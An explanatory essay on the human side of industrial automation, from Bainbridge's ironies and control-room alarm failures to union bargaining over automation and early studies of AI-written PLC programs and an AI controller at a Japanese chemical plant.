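Operators also have to work out what is wrong, which requires understanding how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting on a process and seeing what happens, and a classroom course cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

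Knowing the plant's current state also matters. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this.

Better equipment makes all this worse because it gives operators less practice with faults. Suppose a plant has five crews, and a fault that needs hand control occurs once a year. Each crew meets it about once in five years. If improved controllers reduce such faults to one every five years, each crew meets it about once in 25 years, and when one occurs, many operators will never have dealt with one before. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

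Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

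Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. In the water tank described earlier, integral action holds the level at 200 centimetres. If the tank springs a small leak, the controller keeps the level there by opening the inlet valve a little further, and it continues to open the valve as the leak grows. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer stop the level from falling. Bainbridge wanted control systems to monitor unusual valve movements like these as well, and to fail obviously.

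Bright had rated operators' skill at the highest levels of mechanisation as close to nothing. He was rating routine operation, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with emergencies, so both could be right about the same operator. She accepted that reducing a job to monitoring deskilled it, and thought that operators who insisted on high pay were defending a status that the work no longer justified. Some operators also tried to keep their skill. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

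*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that an unskilled person would not know what to look for when monitoring. It also treats the variability of human behaviour as an asset, and argues that few of the usual remedies would work without it.

Bainbridge based her argument on experiments about memory, attention and flying, and on examples from industry. She did not measure how many operators had lost skill, or how much they had lost. Accidents are one place to look for the effects she predicted.

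### Pipeline leaks that operators missed

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) reviews 13 serious accidents on hazardous-liquid pipelines from April 1992 to October 2004. In ten, some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident more severe. The main problem was the delay before operators began to limit the damage.

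NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the pipeline regulator, describes spills at Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996 and Winchester, Kentucky, in 2000. At Gramercy, leak-detection software picked up the spill within three minutes. An alarm showed that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it, but it appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the operator did not read it to the end. When the same alarm came up by itself an hour later, he understood it and acted. At Winchester, the software detected the spill in one minute, but the operators did not shut down the line until two hours after the first alarm.

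The Gramercy operator said he always saw certain leak alarms when he adjusted that part of the line. His company's system was producing 150 to 200 leak alarms a day. If there were one real leak every two years, 150 alarms a day would mean about 110,000 false alarms for every true one, and an operator who ignored them all would almost always be right. Operators had learned to dismiss alarms through a great deal of practice, which is different from the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

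Bainbridge's argument about rare events fits the pipelines better. Companies trained operators mainly on the job, where they became good at daily running but seldom saw a leak. The NTSB raised questions about training, selection or qualifications in six of the accidents. Many of these operators had probably never had the chance to learn how to handle a leak, so they had not necessarily lost a skill. They resemble the second generation that worried Bainbridge more than her former experts.

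Tiredness is another explanation for some of the errors. Eleven of the twelve companies the NTSB visited used rotating twelve-hour shifts. At Fork Shoals, South Carolina, where the board judged the training inadequate, the operator had also been awake for 17 hours and had just switched from day to night shifts. Companies did not have to report such details to the regulator, so the NTSB could not estimate how many accidents fatigue had helped cause.

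### Too many alarms, and none

On 24 July 1994 an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, some hours after an electrical storm had upset the plant. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, which was too fast for anyone, however skilled, to read and judge each one. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the screens gave no proper overview of the process. The system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The Executive also criticised the maintenance, a modification made without a risk assessment, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Most of these are failures of design and management, which Bainbridge's first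 irony covers better than her argument about fading skill.

Before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed silently. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, found that operators received no new alarms after 14:14. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect that the system had stopped. By then the company had lost major transmission lines, including one at 15:05 and one at 15:41. The failures began to spread across the region just before 16:06, so the operators had at most a little over twenty minutes left.

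NERC partly blamed the operators for not noticing that their alarm software had crashed. But a screen without alarms looks the same whether the software has crashed or nothing is wrong. Bainbridge had raised this difficulty twenty years earlier and suggested "alarms on alarms".

Working alarms would have reported the lost lines but might not have warned of the falling voltage, because FirstEnergy's voltage limits were low. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* found that the company accepted voltages down to 90 per cent of the normal rating, where most of its neighbours required at least 95, and set its alarms at 92. At 16:00 the voltage at one important substation was still around 93 per cent, above the alarm setting. The company's engineers and planners had therefore misjudged the system before any operator did. FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout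 by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, but its staff did not understand how bad the situation was.

### The accidents that did not happen

Accident investigators study only failures, and only a small share of them. According to the Volpe Center, a federal transport research institute, the regulator received 1,401 reports of hazardous-liquid spills between 1988 and 1994, about 200 a year. At that rate, about 2,500 spills would have occurred in the period the NTSB studied, and the 13 accidents it examined would be about 0.5 per cent of them. The NTSB began the study because leaks had gone unnoticed after SCADA screens had shown signs of them, so it is unsurprising that SCADA played a part in most of the accidents it examined.

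Accident reports don't cover leaks that software catches early or pressure surges that a controller corrects in a second. The invented figures below show how misleading this omission can be.

| For every 100 dangerous disturbances | Hand control | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers correct them alone | 0 | 95 |
| Operators have to deal with them | 100 | 5 |
| Operators fail, and an accident follows | 10 | 3 |
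| Share of operators' attempts that fail | 10% | 60% |

Automation has prevented seven accidents out of ten. The reports on the other three describe operators who could not cope. These operators may have lost skill, or they may be as skilled as ever and now face only the hardest cases. Accident reports cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody tested the same operators before automation.

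The NTSB compared pipelines with and without leak-detection software. Of 28 systems that had leaks of more than 50,000 gallons, 16 had the software, which was the first to detect the leak in six cases. Members of the public or other outsiders discovered two of those 16 leaks, compared with five of the 12 on lines without the software. The numbers are small and the pipelines differed in other ways. The comparison may also understate the software's benefit, because it leaves out any leaks the software caught before they reached 50,000 gallons.

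### Remedies and what they achieved

Reducing the number of alarms is the remedy with the clearest result. After Gramercy, the company reviewed its leak alarms and cut them from between 150 and 200 a day to 60. The NTSB accepted this as sufficient but gave no figures on whether operators then recognised real leaks sooner. At a rate of one real leak every two years, operators would still see about 44,000 false alarms for each true one. Another oil company sorted its alarms into three classes and required operators to act on alarms in the highest class and record what they did. More than a quarter of the companies in the NTSB's survey did not rank their alarms, and 26 of 78 control centres had no plan for reviewing them.

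In 1999 EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, published a guide to alarm design that many process companies adopted. Under the guide, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal running, and up to ten are manageable in the first ten minutes after an upset. At Milford Haven the rate was about 25 times the guide's limit for an upset.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift to keep up their manual skill. If that was impossible, they needed a simulator. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses.

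Only 23 of 91 pipeline control centres had simulators when the NTSB asked. Training staff who used them called them invaluable for teaching leak detection, because a trainee might never see a leak on the job. NERC recommended simulations for grid operators after the blackout for much the same reason. The support for simulators here is the judgement of experienced people, with no comparison of operators trained with and without them.

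Some evidence suggests that better displays help operators. One pipeline company put the volumes entering and leaving a section on a single screen, and its operators could identify leaks quickly. Elsewhere the NTSB found cluttered screens, poor contrast and colours that a colour-blind operator could not tell apart. Bainbridge, who was more cautious about displays than most designers, warned that if a screen presents the plant so clearly that operators do not have to think, they may learn less about how it works and be less able to manage without the screen.

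The experiments she cites on computer assistance also had mixed results. People controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. In another study, computer advice made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. An aid therefore seems to help most when the workload is high, but the workload on a routine control-room shift is low.

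PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), a rule from the US pipeline regulator, required companies that use SCADA to adopt several of these remedies. The companies must manage their alarms, train their control-room staff and prevent fatigue. After every reportable accident, they must also determine whether anything done in the control room contributed to it.

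## Contracts, strikes and laws: how labour responded

Unions were bargaining over staffing levels in automated plants decades before the pipeline regulator wrote rules for control rooms. They also bargained over advance notice of new equipment, retraining, protection against layoffs, and which trade should do which work. How much they won depended heavily on whether a strike could stop production. In American oil refineries, automatic control was making it harder for strikes to do so by 1959, ten years before the first PLC ran in a car plant.

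### How managers kept refineries running

A refinery used to be a good target for a strike. It processes crude oil from many fields, so closing it hurts a company more than closing any one oilfield, and shutting down and restarting the units is slow and dangerous. *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines* (Priest, 2018) follows Gulf Coast refinery unions from their victories after the Second World War to their later defeats. The table draws on that history.

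| Strike | What happened to the refineries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1945, industry-wide | They shut, and President Truman authorised the Navy to seize them | 18 per cent pay rise |
| 1952, a month | A third of national capacity shut, not counting California | 15 per cent pay rise |
| 1959, Standard Oil of Indiana, 191 days | Engineers, clerks and supervisors ran several units | The company could assign work across craft lines |
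| 1961–62, Gulf at Port Arthur, six weeks | 600 supervisors and technical staff ran part of the plant | Contractors could do many maintenance jobs |
| 1962–63, Shell, almost a year at Houston | Staff ran three refineries close to capacity | Operators took on routine maintenance, and Shell cut about 890 jobs |
| 1969, industry-wide, 38 days | Supervisors and technical staff ran plants | Workers stopped paying into their pensions; Shell loosened work rules in California |
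| 2015, 15 plants | Shell announced a restart at Houston without union labour | Mostly weak language on contractors and fatigue |

The union contracts of the mid-1950s fixed the boundaries between jobs. If something in an operator's area needed a small repair, the operator had to call a welder, pipefitter or electrician. Remote and automatic controls then left operators with fewer valves to turn and gauges to check, and managers argued that operators now had time to do small repairs themselves. Managers called the rules featherbedding, meaning pay for labour that nobody needs. From 1958 they cut jobs, merged crafts and brought in cheaper contractors for large maintenance work.

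Standard Oil of Indiana wanted pipefitters to do routine jobs such as rewiring an electrical panel. The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW) objected that the company could then fire a pipefitter for doing an electrician's work badly. This dispute led to the 1959 strike, in which managers first found that they could restart units without the union.

Priest doubts that companies automated to beat the unions. Controls had been improving since the First World War, but the labour savings were not large enough for managers to see an opportunity until the late 1950s. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 also helped managers by banning sympathy strikes and letting companies classify more employees as supervisors, who were outside the union and could work through a strike.

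### The Shell strike of 1962–63

On 19 August 1962, about 5,200 workers went on strike at Shell's refineries and chemical plants in Houston, Norco (Louisiana) and Wood River (Illinois). The main issues were merged jobs and contracting out. Shell announced it would bring all three sites back into full production, and trained researchers, accountants and secretaries to work alongside its engineers and supervisors.

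Less than seven weeks later, Shell's newsletter for Houston staff (Shell, 1962) reported that Norco was running at full capacity, about 120,000 barrels a day, and Wood River at about 125,000. It also reported that Houston's catalytic cracker had just taken in more than 60,000 barrels in a day, its highest rate ever. The newsletter was partly meant to keep up morale (it also describes a steak dinner for nearly 200 supervisors), and union officials suspected Shell of exaggerating. But Priest also concludes that within three months the refineries were close to capacity with half the usual workforce.

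Shell had shown that people outside the union could do the work for long enough to outlast a strike, but not that half the workforce was unnecessary. The staff worked twelve-hour shifts seven days a week, or 84 hours. If they kept that up, half the usual number of people worked slightly more hours in total than a full crew on a 40-hour week.

Wood River and Norco settled first. Houston held out until August 1963, then accepted new contract language on maintenance, with limits on what operators had to do. Texas Monthly's *Labor Pains* says the workforce at the Houston complex fell from 3,000 to 1,500 between 1958 and 1963, and names both automation and a weaker market as causes. Most of those who lost their jobs were young, because the union had protected workers by seniority.

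From then on, OCAW bargained mainly over pay, benefits and safety. In 1973 it tried to influence staffing through safety by proposing joint health and safety committees, under a system in which arbitrators could have set crew sizes where safety required it. Several major companies accepted the union's language, but Shell called the proposal featherbedding in disguise. After a strike of about four months and a national boycott of Shell petrol, the union accepted committees that could only advise.

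Supervisors could keep some refineries running during strikes, but not all. The World Socialist Web Site (2015), a partisan source, reports that when the union struck about 100 companies in 1980, most of the companies said supervisors could operate the equipment, but three refineries in Ohio and Wyoming had to close. The Los Angeles Times article *2,000 Mobil Refinery Workers Walk Out in Three-State Strike* reports that supervisors and managers kept three Mobil refineries running during a smaller dispute over union representation in key jobs.

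### When a few technicians can stop a system

Automation made it easier to run a refinery through a strike because managers had fewer posts to fill. A post staffed day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, which is about four people on normal hours or two on twelve-hour shifts without days off. Suppose new controls cut a refinery's posts from 60 to 20. On twelve-hour shifts, the company would then need 40 replacements who understood the plant to keep running, rather than 120. Many refineries could find 40 among their own engineers and supervisors.

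A smaller crew can also make a strike more effective. If nobody else can do the job, a few workers can stop the whole plant, and their union can afford to support them for a long time. In 1981 British civil service unions disrupted tax collection for months by calling out selected groups of staff, including some at the computer centres that handled tax payments. Low stocks of parts can give production workers similar power. In 1998 strikes by about 9,200 workers at two General Motors parts plants in Flint, Michigan, halted most of the company's North American car production. Neither case involved industrial controllers, but both show that a small stoppage can disrupt a much larger system when its parts are tightly connected.

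Refinery operators could stop a connected system, but companies could replace them too easily. During another strike at the Houston complex, the union charged that exhausted and inexperienced people were running the units. Shell answered that many of them were supervisory and technical staff with direct experience. Engineers often knew the controls best, and they worked through the strike.

Electricians who maintain PLCs are probably in between, because engineers and outside contractors can also read ladder logic. Electricians are hardest to replace in plants where the programs are badly documented.

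Workers who are easy to replace can still win if other unions support them. In November 1965 oil workers in British Columbia were on strike against the B-A Oil Company for protection from automation. The Western Canadian Lumber Worker (1965) reports that more than 300 representatives of other unions agreed to stop using petroleum products for 48 hours from midnight on 24 November if there was no settlement. Unions that used none would stop work for the same period. The woodworkers' union, the IWA, credited the threat with forcing a settlement and called the result a breakthrough in job security, but it was not a neutral judge because it had helped to organise the action. In the United States, the ban on sympathy strikes prevented unions from using this tactic.

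### What American contracts secured

American unions rarely tried to keep new machines out of factories. In 1984 OTA found that they concentrated on helping workers adjust, and that more contracts required advance notice of new technology and related training. AT&T and its local telephone companies had just agreed to pay to retrain any worker whose job new technology eliminated, and to offer that worker another job.

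The machinists' union wanted much more. Its Workers' Technology Bill of Rights was a list of ten demands that local unions could use as a guide in negotiations. It called for:

- a share of the productivity gains for workers
- retraining and a new job for anyone whom a machine displaced
- a tax on machinery that caused unemployment
- an "absolute right to participate" in management's decisions about new technology, from the first deliberations
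- a right for workers to monitor control rooms, and a ban on using new technology to monitor individual workers

No law backed these demands. In one California negotiation, the union asked only for retraining for displaced workers, and the company ignored the request.

Car workers won more substantial protection in 1984, when General Motors and the United Auto Workers agreed on a "jobs bank" that kept workers on the payroll if new technology eliminated their jobs. The agreement protected existing workers, but falling sales could still lead to layoffs, and a plant could still shrink as workers retired. The companies and the union ended the arrangement during the industry's financial crisis in 2009.

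Training clauses did not guarantee better work either. Edward Salerno's electronics course did not lead to a skilled job at Linden. A useful clause for someone in his position would have covered access to the skilled job as well as the lessons. None of the provisions OTA described gave workers a right to program the equipment, and programming was not on the machinists' list. In Kelley's survey, managers usually decided who did the programming.

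A narrower agreement did change how one firm used its equipment. The aircraft company with 66 monitored machine tools had promised its union not to use the monitoring data to discipline anyone. OTA thought this was one reason machinists accepted the system, though the machinists said individual supervisors could still punish people informally.

In return for job security, employers usually wanted looser job classifications. A rule that only an electrician may touch a cabinet protects electricians, but it makes less sense when one fault can involve wiring, hydraulics and software. For this reason, OTA expected non-union plants to adapt faster.

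Contracts are also a biased record of what happened to workers. Unions represented only about a quarter of American employees in 1980, and a union needed some strength to get a technology clause. At the small non-union machine shops OTA visited, workers seemed to accept more automation as inevitable, whether or not they liked it, and no contract recorded what they wanted from their employers.

### Norway, Sweden and West Germany

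In northern Europe, workers gained a voice in new technology through national agreements and laws rather than plant-by-plant bargaining. Norwegian unions and employers made a national agreement on computer systems in 1975 that let workers elect a shop steward to deal with these systems. Legislation then extended similar rights to workplaces without a strong local union.

| Country | What workers secured | Main limit |
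|---|---|---|
| Norway | Advance notice of technological changes, access to company data banks, training, and participation in decisions about the content of their jobs | Employers had to make efforts to avoid repetitive and machine-paced work, but the law did not ban it |
| Sweden | Negotiation with the union before any major change, including new technology; influence over the design of the workplace | Employers could decide alone if talks failed |
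| West Germany | Elected works councils at plants, and seats on supervisory boards | Councils could block equipment that monitored workers, but for most other machines had only a right to information and consultation |
| United States | Whatever a union could win in its contract, most often notice and training | Most workers had no union |

The Norwegian law of 1977 required employers to try to avoid work in which a machine or conveyor prevented people from varying their speed. In Norway, the union at OTA's car plant could therefore have cited the law to challenge the small banks of parts before anyone built the line.

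Sweden also taxed employers' payrolls to finance a fund for research and training on the work environment. West Germany's government ran a research programme on the "humanisation of work" from 1974 and wrote some of the programme's findings into workplace regulations the following year.

Large Japanese firms had usually reassigned workers displaced by new technology, but only by custom. In the early 1980s Nissan agreed in a contract to consult the union before introducing labour-saving equipment, and not to dismiss, lay off or downgrade anyone because of it.

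These rights are much better documented than their effects. OTA described them in detail but reported little about whether they changed jobs or machines. It also questioned how much say ordinary German employees had in their works councils. In 1981, four years after the Swedish law on negotiation took effect, a government commission still found that greater use of computer technology in manufacturing increased isolation at work.

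The job redesign at Hunsfos came before these laws, and the favourable results that Dauth and colleagues found for German workers do not isolate the effect of works councils. The case for these laws therefore rests mostly on the view that workers should have a say in how their jobs change, even without proof that this leads to better machines.

### The ports: a veto and its price

American dockworkers are among the few groups that have kept strong control over automation through a contract. The terms differ between the two coasts. In 2008 the West Coast union accepted the employers' right to automate in return for maintenance and repair work on the new equipment. The contract stated that robotics would replace some equipment operators, according to a letter by the employers' association, PMA (2019). The association wrote the letter to oppose a local union branch that was trying to stop an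 automated terminal in Los Angeles, so at least some members had come to regret the exchange.

On the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won much tighter limits on automation. Its 2018 contract prohibited fully automated terminals (S&P Global, 2023). It also barred semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), which in effect gave the union a veto over that equipment.

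The ILA went on strike for three days in October 2024 after its contract ran out. It suspended the strike when the employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides also reached an agreement on automation (ABC News' *Longshoremen reach tentative agreement with ports, shippers, averting a potential strike*). They reached one in January 2025, a week before a second strike was due, and nearly 99 per cent of votes were in favour (Schuler, 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*).

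Its strength was partly political, because Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly backed the union's position and told the employers so by telephone. The ILA called his support key to the deal, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike*.

The new agreement extends the 2018 terms, with some changes, until September 2030 (USMX and ILA's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025)). One change concerns semi-automated cranes, which workers operate by video. One person can run several of them, whereas each traditional crane has at least one operator. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers will add one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use. That still leaves fewer jobs than traditional cranes would need. The new jobs in New Jersey will be in maintenance,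 so they may not go to the operators who lose work. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes.

Another change may matter more in the long run. If a joint committee cannot agree on a new technology within 30 days, the dispute goes to binding arbitration, according to a union leader quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), which opposed the deal. Under the old clause, the union could block semi-automation by refusing to agree on staffing. Now an arbitrator can set staffing over the union's objection. The union kept its ban on full automation but seems to have given up its veto over semi-automation in return for guaranteed jobs and the right to argue its case in arbitration.

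The employers argue that such limits make ports less competitive. In USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), they point out that most ports have little new land, so terminals can grow only by moving more cargo through the space they have. On this view, dockworkers could also lose jobs under the limits if shippers take their cargo elsewhere. The ILA replies that it will not accept any automation that harms existing jobs. Its contract also weakens the employers' argument somewhat because it covers ports from Maine to Texas. No port on those coasts can undercut another by automating with fewer people, although some cargo could still go through Canada or the West Coast.

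Employers' warnings of lost competitiveness are more credible for a factory than for a port, because a car plant that has to keep every electrician competes with foreign plants that don't, and buyers can switch easily. It is harder to know how much business ports have lost because of the restrictions, since both sides wrote their statements to win a negotiation.

### AI clauses and the lockout at Whiting

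Refinery workers tried to negotiate limits on artificial intelligence in the national contract that took effect in 2026. The United Steelworkers, which had absorbed OCAW's successor, represented about 30,000 workers in the talks. Refiners already used AI to predict equipment failures and fine-tune their units. Mike Smith, the union's chief oil negotiator, said in OPIS's *US Refineries, Union to Begin Contract Talks in January* that the union wanted to make sure the technology did not "displace or diminish our members or their jobs".

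Standards for the use of AI were one of the sticking points in the union's talks with Marathon Petroleum, which bargained for the industry, according to sources quoted in Devdiscourse's *Union extends talks with Marathon, averting strike at refineries*. The two sides settled in February. *Union agrees to US refineries contract, averting nationwide strike* (Seba and Jao) lists a 15 per cent pay rise over four years and a $2,500 bonus, but nothing on AI. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a harsh critic of the union's leaders, says the deal has no binding language to protect jobs from new technology. Local contracts could still include such language.

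BP refused to follow the national agreement at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, which processes about 440,000 barrels a day. In March 2026, BP locked out about 800 workers there after 98 per cent of the union's members at the refinery had rejected its final offer. The union says the offer would have cut jobs and expanded the use of AI. BP replied that most of its proposals were already in use elsewhere (Ramirez-Franco, 2026, *Inside the nearly 5-month labor lockout at BP's Whiting refinery*). *BP's Whiting Refinery USW Workers Authorize Potential Strike* (Kubzansky, 2026) reports that AI surveillance of employees was also an issue, so the union was resisting much the same thing as the machinists had in the 1980s.

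BP prepared for the dispute much as Shell had, but did more in advance. Its replacement crew had completed over 80,000 hours of training in the past year, a spokesman said in Chemical Processing's *Union Leaders Criticize BP's Lockout of Over 800 Workers at Indiana Refinery*. That would be 100 hours each for 800 people, or two and a half working weeks. The union said BP was gambling with public safety by using inexperienced people. But the team consisted of current and former employees, according to Rep. Frank Mrvan's office, so some of them must have known the plant well.

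In the 1960s, companies survived strikes by running without union workers. BP used the same ability to lock out workers at Whiting. The company said it could not run a refinery safely under the threat of a strike at 24 hours' notice, and a lockout let it choose when the stoppage began. ExxonMobil had similarly locked out about 650 workers at Beaumont, Texas, for ten months in 2021 and 2022. The workers went back under a contract that ended the union's role in deciding a quarter of job assignments.

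A second lockout, in 2026 at the Phillips 66 refinery in New Jersey, the largest on the East Coast, led to a tentative deal (CBS News, *New Jersey oil refinery, locked-out union workers reach tentative deal*). The Whiting dispute was still going on in late November, when an Indiana judge ruled for BP over unemployment benefits. *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits* (Buganski, 2026) reported that nearly 700 of the workers might have to repay their benefits.

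## Early measurements of AI in industrial control and in other work

The refinery unions that bargained over AI in 2026 had little evidence of how it affects plant jobs. Researchers have mostly measured how often a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a working PLC program.

### From a written request to a control program

Control engineers often start from a control narrative, a document in which process specialists describe in ordinary prose what the plant should do. It can be anything from five pages long to more than 500. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, describe a tool by the equipment maker ABB that turns such a document into a control program. One example is the reactor of a fertiliser plant, where acid may flow in only while the tank is between 20 and 90 per cent full. The tool works in steps:

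1. It splits the narrative into sections, each covering one part of the plant.
2. An LLM chooses the ready-made software blocks that the section needs, such as a level sensor or a PID controller, and a control strategy. Here the strategy is to keep two inflows in a fixed ratio.
3. The LLM names the blocks, connects them, and sets the alarms and the interlocks (rules that stop one device because of the state of another).
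4. Conventional software, with no AI in it, lays the result out as a function block diagram, one of the IEC 61131-3 notations.
5. An engineer checks and tests the diagram, then loads it onto a controller.

ABB's researchers tested it on 65 sections from ten invented but realistic plants. The LLM, GPT-5, chose the right strategy every time, made 98.6 per cent of the strategy's connections correctly and got 168 of 173 alarm settings right.

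Koziolek and colleagues also estimated that the tool saves 94 to 96 per cent of human labour, which is too generous. They put the time to check one section at about 43 minutes and assumed that drawing it by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes. They allowed five minutes for correcting the tool's output. They left checking out of both totals because engineers have to do it either way. With checking included, the saving is between 63 and 72 per cent. That would still be large, but it rests on assumed times, since nobody timed engineers doing the work.

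### Programs that compile and programs that work

Most other research uses Structured Text, one of the text languages in IEC 61131-3. The first systems relied on compilers and model checkers to check code. A compiler rejects code with faulty grammar or mismatched data types. A model checker searches the states a program can reach for one that breaks a stated rule, such as a rule that two valves never open together.

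LLM4PLC, an early system, sent error messages from both tools back to the LLM and needed a user to guide it. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole cycle with several AI agents. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable programs for 68 per cent of easy tasks and 42.3 per cent of medium ones, according to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026). Two months after Agents4PLC, *AutoPLC* (2024) reported a 78 per cent pass rate on the same 23 tasks.

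These early scores may not be reliable. The benchmark later grew to 117 tasks, and engineers who audited it for *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found faulty tests in 43 of them. On the corrected version, the SemaPLC system passed 72.6 per cent of tasks on average across seven LLMs and 82.1 per cent with GPT-5.5, the best of them. A program passed if the model checker confirmed at least 80 per cent of the required properties, so a pass could leave some unproven. In a separate set of programs, the checker could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties of programs with timers, which are among the most common elements of a plant sequence.

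Running the program avoids that problem. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, ran LLM-written programs for 301 tasks alongside correct reference programs and compared the outputs after every scan. Across eight LLMs and four prompting methods, 84 per cent of the programs compiled but 72 per cent behaved correctly. When the LLMs wrote code directly, with no repair cycle, the success rate fell from 87 per cent for tasks of up to 20 lines to 49 per cent for those of more than 80.

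One failure shows why a test should compare outputs at every scan. The program had to move a row of four on-off values along by one place and put a new value in the first. GPT-4o wrote the new value into the first place before copying the old one to the second, so the new value spread to all four places in a single scan. Two scans later a reset cleared the row, and the outputs matched again. A test that checked only the final outputs would have passed this program. Chen and colleagues found that such a test would have missed 98 of the 157 failures they examined.

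A program may produce correct outputs and still fail at its task, because equipment takes time to respond. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connected the programs to a simulated plant. In one case, a program told a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and raised the lift. If the gripper was slow, though still within its specified range, the lift went up without the workpiece.

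| What the test required of GPT-5.5's programs | Share that met it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | 96.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Its outputs are right at every scan | 84.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| A model checker confirms at least 80% of the required properties, after automatic repairs | 82.1% | Tu and colleagues |
| A simulated plant completes an easy task | 84.0% | Kim and colleagues |
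| A simulated plant completes a medium task | 84.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| A simulated plant completes a hard task | 24.5% | Kim and colleagues |

In the hard tasks, separate jobs compete for the same equipment, as they often do in a real factory. Safety was also much worse in these tasks, with GPT-5.5's programs breaking a safety rule in 65 per cent of runs on hard motion-control tasks and 32 per cent on hard material-handling tasks. AI developers have since released stronger models, so these rates may be out of date. A fair comparison between models and control engineers would need the engineers' first drafts for the same tasks, since people's programs have faults too.

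Extra layers of checking did not reliably help in the simulated plant. In one task, a gripper had to release a workpiece before the receiving device could confirm receipt. The program waited for that confirmation before releasing the workpiece, so the task never finished. The AI system that wrote the program had also written the model checker's rules, with the same error, so the program passed.

### Vendors' claims and control engineers' jobs

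Companies that sell these tools report large savings. Tu and colleagues, several of whom work for the robot maker KUKA or its owner, Midea, report that AI assistance has cut PLC development time at KUKA by 45 per cent on average. They do not say how many projects this covers or how they measured the time. In 2026 Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes and tests code inside the software that engineers already use to program its PLCs. Siemens says that the agent works two to five times faster than people do by hand and makes engineering 50 per cent more efficient. These two figures must measure different things, because working twice as fast halves the time a task takes, while getting 50 per cent more done per hour cuts it by a third. The announcement defines neither figure. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilots, which is stronger evidence that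 companies are interested in the agent than that it produces savings.

None of this measures the effect on jobs. If KUKA's figure is right, its programmers would need about 1.8 times as many projects to stay equally busy. A typical custom project there takes about one person-month of programming and debugging, so a large saving might persuade more customers to order one. But KUKA's staffing figures are not public.

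Predictions about control engineers' work agree, though they come from interested parties. In Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering*, engineers review AI output instead of building from scratch. In *The Control Engineering Skills That Matter More as AI Capabilities Expand*, written for an association of firms that install control systems, Brooks-Zak (2026) expects knowledge of the process and good judgement to become more valuable. Another article from the association, Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026), assigns AI the repetitive work of moving a plant to a new control system and keeps engineers responsible for validation.

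There is even less evidence about electricians and technicians. Structured Text could put them at a disadvantage, because an electrician who learned on ladder logic may not be able to follow it when a line has stopped. Siemens says its agent can also write ladder logic.

### An AI controller in a chemical plant

Engineers have time to find mistakes in an AI-written program before it runs on equipment. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* warns that when an AI controls equipment directly, its mistakes can cause damage and stop production. The best-documented plant with this kind of direct control is a synthetic-rubber works in Yokkaichi, Japan. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well. The control-system maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed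 the algorithm in 2018 (Yokogawa, 2022).

At one distillation tower, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, without spoiling the product. Conventional controllers had not solved this problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the owner, now called ENEOS Materials, handed the job over:

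1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the AI learned on that.
2. They examined its decisions and sent it back for more training if they could not explain them.
3. For six months the AI only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system.
4. The AI then controlled the process itself, within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed in place, and operators could switch it off.

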